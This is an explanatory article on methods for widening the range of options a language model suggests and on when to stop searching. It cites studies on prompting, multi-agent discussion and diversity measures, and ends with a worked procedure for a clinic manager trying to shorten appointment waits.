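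With separate runs, that extra sentence increased the average distance between ideas by 0.04 to 0.06, where distance is 1 minus the embedding similarity. It used about 10% more tokens, and automatic measures of quality rose too.

Verbalized Sampling offers a similar control through its probability limit. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the limit for Gemini 2.5 Flash, its poems, stories and jokes all became more varied.

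Neither instruction specifies where the model should look. A model that avoids its favourite may choose the same second option every time, as the One-Word Census found with mustard. An option can also be unlikely because it is bad. The manager could ask for "five measures that few clinics would think of, each workable with our present staff" and have the model explain how each would shorten the wait for an appointment. Nobody has tested this wording, but the explanations would help her reject measures that are merely odd.

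### "Could you be wrong?"

A second request can bring out information that the first answer left out. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, tried that question on GPT-4o after three kinds of answer:

- The model had paired "home" and "family" with Sara and "salary" and "career" with John. After the question, it pointed out that it had followed gender stereotypes.
- It had answered a medical question about a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ that researchers invented to test whether models admit ignorance. After the question, it recognized that the disorder seemed to be fictional.
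- It had explained that too much choice puts people off choosing. After the question, it mentioned the controversy over this finding, which includes an analysis of 50 experiments with an average effect close to zero.

Hills repeated each example more than ten times with similar results, and reports comparable results from three other models. The third example is the closest to a missing option, because the model had information about the contrary evidence but hadn't included it.

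Hills's demonstration didn't compare the question with a neutral one such as "Can you tell me more?", which might also have brought out the controversy. He also chose cases where the first answer had a known flaw, so they don't show how often the question leads a model to cast doubt on a good answer. The evidence from people is better. In an experiment by Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig, people who considered how their first estimate might be wrong before making a second one improved far more than people who just estimated twice.

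For a list of options, asking "What kinds of measures are missing from this list?" may work better than asking whether the list is wrong. The manager could ask in a new session and provide only her problem and the names of the categories she has covered, so that the original list doesn't influence the reply.

### Separate runs or agents that talk to each other?

Running the same model in several separate sessions keeps one run's ideas from influencing the next. Another option is to have several agents discuss the problem, in the hope that they will correct each other and prompt new ideas.

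Chen and colleagues tested discussions of this kind on more than 10,000 research proposals. A group of agents, mostly running DeepSeek-V3, discussed one of 20 topics, and an editor turned the discussion into a single proposal. The researchers held 50 discussions per topic for each type of group and used the proposals' embeddings to calculate the effective number of different proposals. This score measures how much the proposals varied between separate groups.

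Groups of junior researchers with no leader produced the most variety, scoring 8.08. Groups of experts from different fields produced the least, at 4.65, and groups with a senior leader produced almost as little. A model rated the experts' proposals higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the combination of expertise and hierarchy, which seems to make agents treat agreement as a sign of being right. Seniority alone doesn't explain the loss, since senior personas who talked as equals produced more variety than junior ones.

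Larger groups helped very little. With three agents, the effective number of proposals was about 3.1, and with seven it was about 3.3. Two changes to the discussion did more:

- **Writing alone first.** Agents that used the nominal group technique began the discussion with the most varied ideas.
- **Splitting into subgroups.** These agents regained variety midway and criticized one another more in the second half of the discussion.

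These remedies don't work for every model. GPT-5.1 stayed within the same narrow range of proposals under the arrangements tested, and subgroups seemed to reduce variety with o1-mini, although that comparison also changed the personas. None of the five group types had agents working entirely alone, so the study is better evidence about which discussions narrow the ideas than about how much discussion itself reduces variety.

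Ibrahim and colleagues did include separate runs. In one condition, the model first named five broad directions for the task, and separate runs then produced 30 ideas in each. In others, every run wrote an idea, read one or two ideas from other runs and wrote a new one that differed from them. The table shows how much each method increased the average distance between ideas, compared with plain separate runs:

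| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs, told to stand out | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Separate runs in five directions, told to stand out | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Best version that read other runs' ideas | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Assigning directions worked at least as well as reading other ideas and used fewer tokens. With GPT-5.4, it took 1.6 times as many tokens as plain separate runs, while rewriting after reading two other ideas took 3.7 times as many. On another measure, how evenly ideas spread over different regions of meaning, about seven ideas from the five directions matched all 150 from plain runs.

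Reading other ideas therefore doesn't always narrow a search. In this study, the other ideas were things to avoid and the runs never had to agree, whereas the agents in Chen and colleagues' study had to produce one joint proposal. It also matters whether every run gets the same examples. When all the runs got the same three, it took about 24 ideas to match the spread of the plain runs, compared with about seven when each run got different ones.

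The model generates the five directions itself, so they may all miss an option such as replacing the clinic's visits with telephone calls. The researchers also used creative tasks and measured quality automatically, so the same gains may not appear in a list of practical measures.

Using different models also varies the starting point, but it may help only a little. Liu and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models on real users' requests and scored each model's answers for combined quality and variety, as a percentage of the score for the best possible set of 50 answers. The best single model scored 23.8%. Taking half the answers from each of the two best models raised this to 25.6%, but the same approach lowered the score on another set of requests from 47.0% to 45.6%. Picking the best model for each request with hindsight would have given 33.0% on the first set. Different models suit different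 requests, and a user can't easily tell in advance which one to choose.

Researchers have also tried other starting points. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model think in a mix of languages raised the limit on how varied its answers could be. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes String Seed of Thought, a method that uses random strings of characters as a source of randomness.

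### How often repeated runs miss an option

The pass@k formula also works in reverse. An option with probability p of appearing in one run has a (1 − p)^n chance of not appearing in n independent runs:

| Chance per run | Missed in 20 runs | Missed in 60 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 5% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 2,995 |

Repeating the same request works reasonably well for finding an uncommon option, but it is nearly useless for finding one that the model hardly ever gives. Changing the request can help much more. Suppose telephone follow-up has a 0.1% chance of appearing in response to the manager's usual request, but a 5% chance when she asks the model to answer as a receptionist. If she makes 60 runs with the usual request, she has a 94% chance of missing it. If she makes 20 of those runs with the receptionist request instead, the chance falls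 to 34%. She doesn't need to know in advance which version of the request will help, as long as she tries one that does.

### When to stop

The manager can't calculate these chances for an option she hasn't thought of, but she can estimate how often new ones are still turning up. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a method for this while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is

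chance that the next idea is new ≈ kinds seen exactly once / ideas collected

If she has 60 ideas and 18 kinds appear only once, the estimate is 18/60, or 30%. To see why it works, imagine removing each of the 60 ideas in turn and asking whether it would be new to someone who had seen the other 59. It would be new only if no other idea was of the same kind, which is true of 18 of them.

The result depends on how she merges duplicates. If she decides that some of the 18 are versions of other ideas and only 12 remain, the estimate falls to 20%. The method also assumes independent draws from the same source, but a model writing a list tends to avoid repeats. Counting whole runs is safer. If 7 of 12 runs contributed at least one kind that no other run had, there is roughly a 58% chance that another run will add something.

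Most importantly, the estimate covers only options that this model gives when sent these requests. The number of kinds seen once could fall to zero while telephone follow-up is still missing, because an option that never appears doesn't affect the count. Meincke and colleagues ran into this limit with a related method, which ecologists use to estimate fish populations by marking and recapturing fish. They estimated that GPT-4 could produce about 3,700 different product ideas with the plain request and about 4,700 when asked for titles first. The task was the same both times, so neither figure can be the number of possible products. A low Good–Turing estimate is a reason to stop repeating the same requests, but not to conclude that the list is complete.

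### Shortening the list without narrowing it again

A wide search can leave far more options than anyone wants to compare in detail, and a shortlist of the highest-scoring ones may consist of near-copies. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, reduce this risk by subtracting a penalty for similarity:

score = fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest option already chosen

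Suppose same-day appointments are already on the manager's shortlist. Leaving half of each day unbooked has a fit of 0.80 but a similarity to same-day appointments of 0.9, so it scores 0.62. Nurse triage has a fit of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.3, so it scores 0.69 and is added first.

Xu and colleagues used this rule to recommend one research topic to each of 95 AI researchers, choosing from five candidates per person. Compared with giving everyone their best-fitting topic, the rule lowered the average similarity between a topic and its nearest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608. The average fit, as judged by a model, hardly changed (0.774 to 0.773). Without the penalty, using a stronger model to write the candidates made the chosen topics more alike.

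### A worked procedure for the clinic

The manager could put these methods together as follows. Researchers have tested several of the steps separately, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

1. **Write down her own options first.** She defines the problem as the number of days until an appointment, then lists her own ideas. The receptionist and the accountant make their own lists without seeing hers. Research on groups of people supports writing alone first, and Chen and colleagues found a similar benefit in agents. Doing it before using a chatbot is an inference from the evidence on fixation.

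2. **Prepare four starting points.** One request uses a receptionist persona and another an accountant persona. A third assigns directions that the model has proposed, and a fourth asks for measures that stand out from the usual ones. Personas and directions have both worked in tests, but on product ideas and creative tasks. Whether they work for a clinic is an inference.

3. **Run each request in three fresh sessions.** Each session writes five short titles, makes them more different and then adds a sentence to each, without ranking them. This gives 60 ideas. Tests support writing titles first and asking for several ideas at once. The numbers of sessions and ideas are a judgement about how much she is willing to read.

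4. **Merge the duplicates.** She treats two ideas as the same kind if one change at the clinic would achieve both, and she notes how often each kind appears. A model can do the first sorting, but she should check it. The program that Liu and colleagues used to spot equivalent answers agreed with people 79% of the time in one test and 88% in another. Her rule for what counts as the same kind is untested.

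5. **Look for missing categories.** She draws a grid with four rows: reducing demand, adding capacity, using existing capacity better and replacing visits. The columns are doctors, nurses, reception staff and patients. Then she places her staff's ideas and the model's ideas in the grid and looks for empty cells. She also compares it with a published review, a web search and what a neighbouring practice does. For each gap, she asks a fresh session for options. The grid is an inference, partly from the fault-tree experiments, in which people gave too little weight to causes without a branch of their own.

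6. **Check whether to stop.** If 18 kinds appear once among the model's first 60 ideas, she repeats the twelve sessions. If only 9 kinds appear once among 120, the estimate falls to 7.5%, so 20 more ideas would bring one or two new kinds at most on average. She may reasonably stop there. The estimate is an established statistical method, but applying it to lists from a chatbot is an inference, and only step 5 can find what the model never suggests.

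7. **Review the options.** She removes any stated probabilities and any notes on who suggested what, since these could sway the choice. If a model helps with the shortlist, it judges the options in more than one order, and she applies a penalty for near-copies. Tests support both of these measures, while hiding the source of each idea is an inference. Before deciding, she asks how the leading option could be wrong and checks the reply against the clinic's own appointment records.
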